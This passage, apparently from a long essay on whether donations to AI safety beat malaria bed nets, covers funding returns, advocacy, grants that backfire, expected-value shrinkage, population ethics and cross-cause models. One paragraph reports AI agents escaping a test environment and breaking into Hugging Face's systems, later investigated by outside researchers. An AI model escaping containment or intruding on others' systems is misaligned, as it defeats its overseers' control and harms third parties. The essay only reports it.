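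Returns may also not have fallen much as the field has grown. When Coefficient Giving's technical safety team tripled in size, its grants more than tripled, and one of its grantmakers judged that the good done per dollar had stayed about the same. If so, good projects had been going unfunded because there weren't enough staff to assess them. But this is a funder's opinion of its own grants, and it covers a period before the much larger increase of 2026.

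Even a grant that nobody else would have made may change little if the researcher would have done similar work elsewhere. Much safety research takes place inside AI companies, which have the computing power for large experiments. If a nonprofit hires someone who would otherwise have joined a company's safety team, the gain is only the difference between what that person achieves in the two jobs. The Center for AI Safety's summer course scored poorly because it did little to change what its students would go on to study.

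Independence can make that difference large. In July 2026 OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI asked two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate. The Next Web's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* reports that Redwood's chief scientist and two METR researchers spent six days at OpenAI. OpenAI's own staff could have studied the same records, but people outside the company would have had less reason to trust their findings. A donor can verify that the investigation took place, but how much it lowered the risk of a catastrophe is still unknown.

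### Research or political advocacy

The 2026 post *if you want us to win; choose advocacy instead* argues that research now has plenty of money and that donors should pay for lobbying. It lists large recent grants, including $36.6 million for Redwood and nearly $40 million for MATS, which trains safety researchers. By contrast, the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm spent $310,000 on lobbying in 2025, while 11 large technology companies spent more than $105 million. The post argues that safety methods are of little use if companies can ignore them whenever they are slow or expensive, and that only laws can make every company adopt them.

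American tax law helps explain the gap. Donations to ordinary charities, known as 501(c)(3)s, are tax-deductible, but the charities may do only limited lobbying and may not take part in election campaigns. A 501(c)(4) organisation can lobby without limit, but gifts to it are not deductible. Most private foundations avoid such groups, and many donor-advised funds and company matching schemes cannot give them much. Individuals can, so according to the post their money will probably achieve more there than another gift to research would.

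*Where I Am Donating in 2025* (2025) judged policy work and advocacy to be much more neglected than technical research. In late 2025, *AI policy 501(c)(4) recommendations for individual donors* listed several groups seeking funding, including the Secure AI Project and PauseAI US.

Readers of the 2026 post accepted much of its case but corrected some of the details. One pointed out that several advocacy groups are ordinary charities and also short of money, so the type of work matters more than the tax status. The author had found three Coefficient Giving policy grants from 2025 by searching the grants database for the word "policy", but another reader noticed that there were more, including one to the Centre for the Governance of AI.

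The lobbying figures are also weaker evidence than they look. The $105 million appears to cover all federal lobbying by those companies, including lobbying on tax, privacy and competition law. The post gives examples of industry lobbying that seems to have worked, such as the campaign before California's governor vetoed an AI safety bill in 2024, but these don't show that a small increase in lobbying by the other side would work. An extra $1 million would more than quadruple the Center for AI Safety's lobbying and still leave it far behind the industry's. That money may achieve nothing if results depend on matching the industry's access to politicians, but it may achieve a great deal if a few well-informed advocates can change a bill that nobody else is reading closely.

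Zach Stein-Perlman, who advises donors in this area, has estimated that gifts to politicians and campaign groups do about five times as much good as gifts to the best 501(c)(4)s. His estimate is reported in a post whose writer had not checked it.

Tax also affects the comparison with bed nets for donors who can deduct charitable gifts. A donor with an income of $5 million can give $1 million to the Against Malaria Foundation at a cost of about $659,000 after tax. For the same cost, the donor could give only $659,000 to a lobbying group. A dollar of lobbying therefore has to do about 1.5 times as much good as a dollar of bed nets to be the better choice for that donor.

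### Before the new money arrives

Staff at AI companies may soon have far more to give, so some donors think they should give as much as possible before then. Suppose a charity expects $1 million from others this year and $10 million next year, and a donor plans to give it $200,000, split evenly between the two years. Moving the second $100,000 to this year adds about 9% to this year's budget and takes about 1% from next year's. If the benefit grows with the logarithm of the budget, that $100,000 does roughly nine times as much good this year as it would next year.

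Early money can also help a group hire staff and build a track record before large donors arrive. New funders will probably begin with organisations that already exist, so a small grant now could determine which ones receive millions later. Supporters of early giving add that laws and public opinion on AI are taking shape quickly.

Much the same argument applies to health charities, since Berger expects AI fortunes to raise the cost of saving a child's life. The new wealth is a reason to give soon, but it favours AI organisations over bed nets only if it will reduce the value of an extra dollar faster in AI safety than in global health. That seems likely if the money goes mainly to AI safety, which is a much smaller field, and less likely if the donors spread it widely.

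The money may also arrive late or not at all. When FTX promised large grants, people left well-paid jobs to start AI safety organisations, and its collapse left more groups competing for the remaining money. A donor who funds rapid growth now could repeat that mistake. If the money does arrive, it may be hard to spend well, because by one estimate only 30 to 60 people worldwide seriously assess AI safety grants. If assessors remain scarce, good projects could go unfunded even when the field has plenty of money, and a small donor who knows one of them well could still make a difference.

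### When a grant does harm

Malaria nets are very unlikely to cause more deaths than they prevent, but an AI risk grant might raise the chance of catastrophe. Even a small increase would be very harmful, for the same reason that a small reduction is valuable. Counting only people alive today, a grant that adds one microdoom (a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe) does as much harm as $40 million of bed nets does good.

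The usual example is Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI. *OpenAI general support* (2017) explains that the main benefit was meant to come from a partnership in which Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board and help oversee its work on safety and governance. Open Philanthropy thought OpenAI might have far more influence than any safety group if powerful AI arrived within 20 years, and it wanted to be close to such a company. At the time, Karnofsky was engaged to Daniela Amodei and shared a house with her brother Dario, an OpenAI researcher who also advised Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy disclosed these ties, but they made it less independent of the company than a funder would normally want to be.

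Some critics think the seat gave little control, since OpenAI's board later tried to remove its chief executive, Sam Altman, and failed. They also think the partnership gave OpenAI a reputation for safety and encouraged talented people to work there.

One forum user who defended the grant had reviewed the correspondence and was certain that OpenAI would have started without the money, though it would probably have become a for-profit company sooner. This user also credited Karnofsky with encouraging OpenAI's leaders to spend time on safety, and hoped the partnership had slowed the company's progress. Another user recalled hearing that the board seat had led to positive changes that a confidentiality agreement kept secret.

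A sceptic answered that frontier research is partly luck. If each experiment costs $1 million and has a 1% chance of producing a breakthrough, another $30 million buys 30 more chances. For a company that could otherwise afford 100 experiments, that raises the chance of at least one breakthrough from 63% to 73%. For a company that could afford 500, it adds less than a quarter of a percentage point. OpenAI's first backers had pledged up to $1 billion, which favours the defenders if the company could have drawn on those pledges.

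Open Philanthropy planned to review its OpenAI grant thoroughly after three years. In 2022 a forum user who had searched for the review and found nothing asked about it in *Did OpenPhil ever publish their in-depth review of their three-year OpenAI grant?* The user guessed from the lack of further grants that Open Philanthropy had been disappointed. Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, suggested instead that OpenAI no longer needed donations because it could raise money from investors after 2019. Without the review, outsiders cannot tell whether the board seat changed anything important, so the grant remains more a warning about funding AI developers than a measured case of harm. It is weak evidence against donating to METR, which doesn't build advanced AI.

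Safety research can also do harm by making AI more useful. A method that gets a model to follow instructions reliably may reduce accidents, but it may also help a company sell the model and fund a more powerful one. One critic of the student's calculator believed that much past safety research had sped up AI in this way. The student suggested allowing for a 10% chance that research raises the risk by as much as it would otherwise lower it, which would reduce the research's expected value by only a fifth. At even odds, the expected value would fall to zero. The critic wanted something more demanding, a convincing account of why earlier work had backfired and how new work would avoid doing so.

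The default settings of Rethink Priorities' 2023 *Cross-Cause Cost-Effectiveness Model* give a small project on misaligned AI a 96.4% chance of having no effect, and a 30% chance that any effect it does have is harmful. The project would therefore have about a 2.5% chance of helping and a 1.1% chance of doing harm. These figures are assumptions, but they show why a donor needs to consider whether a project might do harm as well as how large its effect might be. Rethink Priorities also warns that in policy work, one group's blunder could damage other groups' chances of influencing the same officials.

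Defenders can reply that donors can choose safer work. Tests for dangerous abilities add little to a model's commercial value, and theoretical research may be hard to turn into a product. This is fair, but it applies only to particular projects, so it does not justify donating to the field in general.

Another danger is that the people meant to scrutinise AI companies will come to depend on those companies' success. Much of the next wave of AI safety money would come from shares in Anthropic and OpenAI. The Next Web argues that a fall in those shares would shrink the budget for scrutiny just when the need for it grew. But if the shares fell because progress in AI had stalled, the need might shrink too. A more direct worry is that donors who own the shares may avoid supporting a pause in AI development or strict regulation.

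Berger replies that philanthropy can pay for safeguards sooner than governments can, and that AI companies should not be left to regulate themselves. He has also said that Coefficient Giving is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation". But his concern about self-regulation also applies to the companies' shareholders, so money from people without a stake in the industry has value beyond the work it funds. METR relies on such money because it takes none from the industry. If critics persuade its small donors to pay for bed nets instead, METR will have few other sources of independent funding.

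## How to compare trial results with speculative estimates

Two donors can accept the same bed net trials and the same guesses about AI risk and still rank the causes differently. They may disagree about how far to trust a rough estimate or how much people not yet born should count. One may also be less willing to make a gift that will probably achieve nothing.

### Made-up probabilities

After people at a 2015 conference called global poverty a "rounding error", Dylan Matthews criticised the arithmetic behind the phrase. *My expected value is bigger than yours* reprints his example of a wizard who demands $10 for a spell to save humanity from extinction. If the future could hold 10<sup>52</sup> people, even an extremely small chance that the wizard is honest seems to justify paying the $10. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who named this puzzle Pascal's mugging, meant it as an example of bad reasoning,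 and has said that people working on existential risk should not argue from tiny probabilities of huge benefits.

Matthews then asked what $1,000 would do at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. If it cut the probability of extinction by 10<sup>−17</sup>, it would save 10<sup>35</sup> lives on average, but if the cut were something like 10<sup>−66</sup>, it would save far less than one life. He didn't believe anyone could tell which figure was right.

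Scott Alexander replied in *Stop Adding Zeroes* (2015) that Matthews's smaller figure, a probability of 10<sup>−66</sup>, is not believable. For comparison, he imagined that a tornado carries off a researcher who is about to switch on a dangerous AI, a meteorite hits him, terrorists blow up the building he lands on, Donald Trump and Bernie Sanders tie in the presidential election, and the researcher turns out to have won the lottery twice in a row. Alexander put the chance of all this at about 10<sup>−65</sup>, ten times Matthews's figure.

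He argued more broadly that made-up numbers can settle a question if no believable number would change the answer. The careers adviser 80,000 Hours had estimated that a typical doctor's work adds about four healthy life-years a year for patients, and that donating a tenth of a $150,000 salary could add 300. The estimate of four is very rough, but the donation would do more good even if the true figure were 50 times as high.

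Whether this works for AI risk depends on whether the donor counts future people. At $5,000 a life, $1,000 of bed nets saves a fifth of a life. If 10<sup>52</sup> future lives are at stake, the same gift to an AI risk organisation does better if it cuts the probability of extinction by more than 2 × 10<sup>−53</sup>, and a lower figure is hard to defend. For a donor who counts only the eight billion people alive today, the threshold is one in 40 billion. Even the larger of Matthews's two figures is 2.5 million times too small, though some published estimates exceed the threshold. So Alexander showed that nobody can defeat Bostrom's argument about future generations just by adding zeroes after the decimal point, but his reply doesn't help a donor who cares only about people alive now.

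It is also uncertain whether the donation helps at all. A grant might raise the risk, as some people think the OpenAI grant did. If the chance of doing harm is about as large as the chance of doing good, the net effect could be close to zero or negative. Neither chance is nearly as remote as the one in the tornado story. Alexander gave less than a third of his donations to existential risk charities and admitted that he couldn't justify the limit.

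### Shrinking a rough estimate

Holden Karnofsky had made a subtler objection four years earlier, in GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011). He criticised donors who multiply several guesses together and act on the result because they think it is as likely to be too low as too high. Suppose someone can save a drowning child by ruining a $1,000 suit, but guesses wildly that $1,000 of medical research would save two lives. Taking that guess literally would mean letting the child drown and giving the $1,000 to research instead.

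Karnofsky gave the example of choosing between a restaurant with three reviews averaging 5 stars and one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75. Most people would trust the second rating more. The beer-ranking website BeerAdvocate adjusted for small numbers of reviews by adding ten imaginary reviews, each at the site's average of 3.66, to every beer's real ones. The same method would give the first restaurant a score of about 4.0 and the second about 4.7.

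Bayesian reasoning applies this idea to charities. A donor starts with a prior, which is what they would expect of a charity before seeing any estimate of its work. They then move from the prior towards the estimate, and move further if the estimate is precise. Dario Amodei, now the chief executive of Anthropic, worked out the mathematics for GiveWell. If both the prior and the errors in the estimate follow a bell curve, then

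**adjusted value = prior + w × (estimate − prior), where w = s² / (s² + e²)**

Here s is the standard deviation of the prior, which measures how much charities differ, and e is the standard deviation of the error in the estimate.

In an invented example, the average charity does 1 unit of good per dollar, and s is 10. A precise estimate based on trials puts bed nets at 10 units. A rough estimate based on guesses puts an AI risk organisation at 1,000.

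| | Estimate | Error (e) | Weight on the estimate (w) | Adjusted value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bed nets | 10 | 2 | 96% | 9.7 |
| AI risk organisation | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.01% | 1.1 |

The AI risk organisation looked 100 times as good as bed nets and now looks about a ninth as good. Many people would instead reduce a rough estimate by a round figure to be safe. Cutting the organisation's original estimate of 1,000 units to 1% of its value would leave 10 units, about level with bed nets. Karnofsky warned that such cuts may seem cautious but still be far too small.

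In his framework a more extravagant claim can even be worth less than a modest one. Suppose the prior is zero with a standard deviation of 1, and the error is as large as the estimate itself, X. The adjusted value is then

**X / (X² + 1)**

An estimate of 10 shrinks to about 0.1, and an estimate of 1,000 shrinks to 0.001. Karnofsky thought this explained why people rightly ignore Pascal's mugger, however many lives the mugger promises to save.

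### How much the prior decides

In the invented example, s is 10, so a value of 1,000 lies about 100 standard deviations above the average charity, and the donor had almost ruled it out before seeing the estimate. If s is 1,000 instead, the AI risk organisation's adjusted value is about 500 and the bed nets stay at 10. The AI risk organisation overtakes the bed nets when s reaches about 95, and a donor can't learn the right value of s from any trial.

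The shape of the prior matters too. Charities may differ by powers of ten, with a few doing hundreds of times as much good as the typical one. Suppose the typical charity does 1 unit of good, one standard deviation is a factor of ten, and the error in the AI estimate is also a factor of ten. The estimate of 1,000 then shrinks to a median of about 32 units and an average of about 119, well above the figure for bed nets.

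David Barry, commenting under Karnofsky's post, used real figures to show how much this matters. A published estimate implied that treating schistosomiasis, a parasitic worm disease, could save a life for about $100. Barry assumed that this was among the best 5% of results for charities doing such work. If the middle 95% of them differed in cost by a factor of 10,000, a donor should expect a typical one to save a life for about $4,500. If they differed by only a factor of ten, the expected cost was $260. Barry thought the disagreement between GiveWell and Giving What We Can over these charities came largely from this assumption about how much their costs differed.

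Karnofsky accepted that priors are debatable. A deworming charity could be compared with other deworming charities, with all health charities or with everything people do to help others, and nobody has measured the average for any of these groups. He relied on his intuition instead, though he admitted that people can use intuition as an excuse to believe what they want. Amodei defended him in the comments, saying that maximising expected value might be the right goal but that calculating it from written probabilities and payoffs was often a poor way to pursue it, because such calculations are too hard to get right.

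Toby Ord, then at Giving What We Can, agreed that donors should shrink rough estimates, for the same reason that someone who scores 150 on one IQ test will probably score lower on the next. But he thought a bell curve was the wrong prior for cases like Pascal's mugging.

Another critic pointed out that some work on extinction has a firm basis. Asteroids as large as the one that killed the dinosaurs hit the Earth about once every 100 million years, so the risk is about one in a million per century. Surveys costing roughly $100 million had ruled out an imminent impact of that size. That is about $10,000 for each life saved among people alive today, only twice the cost of saving a life with bed nets. Anyone whose prior led them to dismiss every large claim about extinction would have dismissed this one. The critic could calculate this cost because asteroid impacts have a known frequency, which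 AI takeovers do not.

Karnofsky replied that he had never meant to rule out existential risk charities in general. He objected to charities that offer no strong evidence of impact and rely on the size of the stakes. He later came to see AI risk as an outstanding opportunity for philanthropy, which is compatible with his 2011 argument if he thought the evidence had improved.

Karnofsky gave more weight to a conclusion when several unrelated kinds of evidence supported it, because their errors are less likely to point the same way. GiveWell has both randomised trials of nets and its comparison of Congolese provinces. Estimates for AI safety mostly multiply similar guesses about how much the work reduces the danger, so another calculation of that kind adds little.

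### Whose lives count

Donors who trust an estimate equally can still value the result differently, depending on whether they count future people. If an AI risk organisation averts a microdoom, a one-in-a-million chance of human extinction, for $400 million, it saves an expected 8,000 present lives at $50,000 each. Bed nets, at about $5,000 per life, are ten times as cost-effective. If a donor also counts the 100 billion future people who might live in the next 10,000 years, the same $400 million saves an expected 108,000 lives at about $3,700 each, and the AI organisation is more cost-effective than bed nets.

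Population ethics is the part of philosophy that deals with the value of creating people, and no experiment can show which of its competing views is right. On the total view, a new happy life adds as much value as extending an existing one by the same number of good years. On person-affecting views, nobody loses anything by never being born, so extinction is bad mainly for the people it kills.

The same views change the value of bed nets. Parents who expect their children to survive may have fewer. If every two lives saved led to one fewer birth, a donor who holds the total view would halve the value of saving those lives. One critic of the Against Malaria Foundation argued that the true effect might be larger, leaving the population about the same size. GiveWell's staff replied that their 2016 estimates already reflected a range of moral views, so most donors wouldn't need to cut the estimates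 much.

The philosopher Jeff McMahan holds that death is worse for people who have a developed interest in their own future, so a 20-year-old's death is worse than a baby's, even though the baby loses more years of life. In GiveWell's calculation for Nigeria, saving children under five accounts for half of the nets' 12x. A donor who gives those deaths half the usual weight would reduce the total to 9x. The same donor would discount the value of preventing extinction much less, because most people are older than five.

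Followers of Epicurus think death isn't bad for the person who dies. For them, the only benefits of bed nets that count would be the 30% that comes from higher incomes, or about 3.6x, plus any value they place on preventing illness and grief. Preventing a quick and painless extinction would be worth very little, because nobody would be left to grieve, so bed nets would be a much better use of a donation.

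A donor who counts future generations when valuing AI risk work should also count them when valuing global health charities. A child saved from malaria may grow up to help others, who help others in turn, and Karnofsky thought that supporters of existential risk work tended to overlook this. The critic who used the asteroid example answered that nets might have such effects, but it would be a remarkable coincidence if the best way to save children now were also the best way to protect the distant future.

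### If the danger never ends

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* that a high risk of extinction can make preventing any one catastrophe less valuable, because another will probably follow. People who care about future generations and think extinction is likely may therefore have less reason to fund AI safety than they seem to.

His simplest model gives every century of human life the same value, v, and the same probability of extinction, r. The future is then worth

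**v × (1 − r) / r**

The future is worth only four centuries of human life if the risk is 20% per century, but 999 centuries if it is 0.1%.

Suppose a donor removes a fraction f of this century's risk. The chance of surviving the century rises by f × r. Survival is worth v / r, since it brings the rest of this century's value and a chance of all the centuries after it. The gain is therefore

**f × r × v / r = f × v**

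The starting level of risk cancels out of the calculation, so halving this century's risk is worth half a century of human life whether the risk started at 20% or at 2%. Removing all of it is worth only one century, far less than the astronomical sums in Bostrom's argument. Thorstad adds that cutting the risk by a trillionth might do less good than lifting several people out of poverty.

A microdoom, a one-in-a-million reduction in risk, is worth less if the assumed risk per century is higher. If the population stays at eight billion, a century contains 800 billion years of life. With a 20% risk per century, averting a microdoom gains four million years of life, which would cost $400 million at Coefficient Giving's bar of $100 each. With a 0.1% risk, it gains 800 million years, worth $80 billion. A pessimist can reply that a large risk is easier to reduce by one in a million than a small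 one. If the same grant removes the same fraction of either risk, it averts more microdooms when the risk is higher, which exactly offsets the lower value of each.

Even $400 million is more than 12 times the $32 million that a microdoom is worth at the same bar if only people alive today count. Thorstad's argument therefore doesn't show that bed nets are better. It doesn't affect the argument based on present lives, but it means that a donor who counts future people depends much more on knowing what a grant achieves.

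Thorstad also tried more generous assumptions. If the value of each century grows with the square of the time elapsed, cutting a 20% risk by a tenth is still worth only 4.5 centuries like the present one. If the donor could instead cut the risk by a tenth in every future century, the gain would be five-ninths of a century. In another paper, *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2024), he describes three common errors and argues that correcting them puts the value of this work well below the leading estimates.

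The best reply is that the danger may be temporary. The astronomer Carl Sagan thought that civilisations pass through a "time of perils" after they gain the power to destroy themselves and before they learn to control it. Suppose the risk stays at r for N centuries and then falls to a lower level. Let S be the value of the future once humanity is safe. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is then worth

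**f × v × [1 − (1 − r)<sup>N</sup>] + f × r × (1 − r)<sup>N−1</sup> × S**

The first part is at most one century, so any very large gain must come from S. The table gives the value, in centuries of human life, of cutting this century's risk by a tenth, assuming the risk is 20% per century until the danger passes.

| Later risk per century | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
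|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

The gain is large only if the danger ends soon and the risk then falls very low, and Thorstad doubts both. Ord hopes humanity will become wiser and more united, but Thorstad argues that if a country with 5% of the world's people began to act for all of humanity, it would have only 20 times as much reason to prevent extinction, and the risk would have to fall by a much larger factor. For India or China, which each have more than 15%, the increase would be less than sevenfold. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who built an economic model of the problem, expects richer societies to spend more on safety. Thorstad replies that the main dangers come from new technology rather than from consumption, and that safety technology can be dangerous too, since a device that deflects asteroids away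 from the Earth could also send one towards it.

Thorstad does not address the reply that matters most for AI. If people build a very capable AI that shares their goals, it might control the other dangers and end the time of perils within decades. Preventing an AI catastrophe would then be worth far more than preventing most other catastrophes. But this holds only if such an AI is possible and would keep the risk low for thousands of years. Rendall (2024), in *Space settlement and the time of perils*, criticises Thorstad's argument but suspects that humanity won't survive in the long run without a "real game-changer".

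### A model with many worldviews

Rethink Priorities' cross-cause model, which guides the fund it launched in May 2026, is the most detailed attempt to put these disagreements into one calculation. It covers eight funds working on global health, lead poisoning, farm animals, nuclear weapons, biological threats and AI. For each fund, researchers run thousands to millions of simulations to produce a range of possible results per dollar instead of a single figure.

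They then score the results under 14 worldviews. Each worldview sets how much a year of life is worth compared with higher income or less animal suffering, and gives a weight between 0 and 1 to effects in each of six periods, from the next few years to more than 500 years away. Rethink Priorities has two reasons for reducing the weight on later periods: an effect may fade, or nobody may be able to say whether it is good or bad overall.

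The weight given to the last period, which covers effects after 500 years, can decide the result. Rethink Priorities' staff confirmed to a reader that any weight meaningfully above zero gives the catastrophe funds a very high score, because the model counts many future generations. Some of the 14 worldviews give that period no weight. Rethink Priorities' *Causes and uncertainty* offers a Bayesian reason to reduce the weight: uncertainty grows with time, so a donor should trust long-range estimates less.

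The worldviews also differ in their attitude to risk. A risk-neutral donor cares only about the average result. Such a donor would choose a hypothetical AI project with a 2.5% chance of doing 1,000 units of good and a 1.1% chance of doing 1,000 units of harm over bed nets that reliably do 10 units of good, because the project does 14 units of good on average.

| Attitude to risk | AI project | Bed nets |
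|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral | 14 | 10 |
| Counts harm twice | 3 | 10 |
| Ignores the best 2.5% of results | −11 | 10 |

A donor who ignores the best outcomes has no reason to fund the AI project, since all of its benefits lie there. One of Rethink Priorities' risk profiles is milder, giving less and less weight to outcomes above the 97.5th percentile. The organisation acknowledges that this threshold is a judgement call and that a different one would have changed the results. Health projects are affected too. In its 2023 model, Rethink Priorities found that much of the expected value of even fairly simple short-term projects came from unlikely combinations of extreme inputs.

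Risk aversion does not always favour bed nets. The donors in the table worry about what their own gift will do, but another donor may worry about how badly things could go for the world and pay extra to make the worst outcome less likely. People buy fire insurance for the same reason, although most policies never pay out. Such a donor would value a small reduction in the chance of extinction more than its average effect suggests.

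Some donors also dislike not knowing the odds, which economists call ambiguity aversion. A donor may give a coin toss and a new policy the same 50% chance of success, but the figure for the policy could easily be wrong. GiveWell's *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty* argues for more hesitation when the reasoning behind a probability is shakier, even after adjusting the probability for doubt. A donor who does this risks penalising the same weakness twice, first by shrinking the estimate and then by distrusting the reduced figure.

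After scoring the funds, Rethink Priorities has to combine worldviews that disagree. Suppose an AI fund scores a million and a health fund scores 10 under a worldview with a 10% weight, while they score 1 and 10 under the remaining 90%. If the model averages the scores, the AI fund comes out far ahead because of a view the researchers think is probably wrong. If the model instead simulates bargaining between the worldviews over the budget, the health fund can get most of the money. The model uses six such methods and averages their recommendations. It allocates an assumed budget of $200 million in steps of $2 million.

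Webster reports in *Cross-Cause Fund* that the first round split more than $700,000 among funds for all three broad causes (global health, animals and catastrophic risks). This split partly reflects the method, since worldviews that favour different causes and share a budget will usually divide it. It is therefore weak evidence that the last dollar does equal good in each cause. Rethink Priorities' Donor Compass tool lets donors enter their own assumptions and see how the recommended split changes.

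Rethink Priorities warned that the 2023 version of its models was inadequate for definitive comparisons. It has had to adjust the current figures by judgement so that funds with cautious estimates, such as GiveWell's, don't lose out to funds with generous ones. It also says on the fund's website that it is less confident about how to divide money among the catastrophe funds than about the rest of the split.
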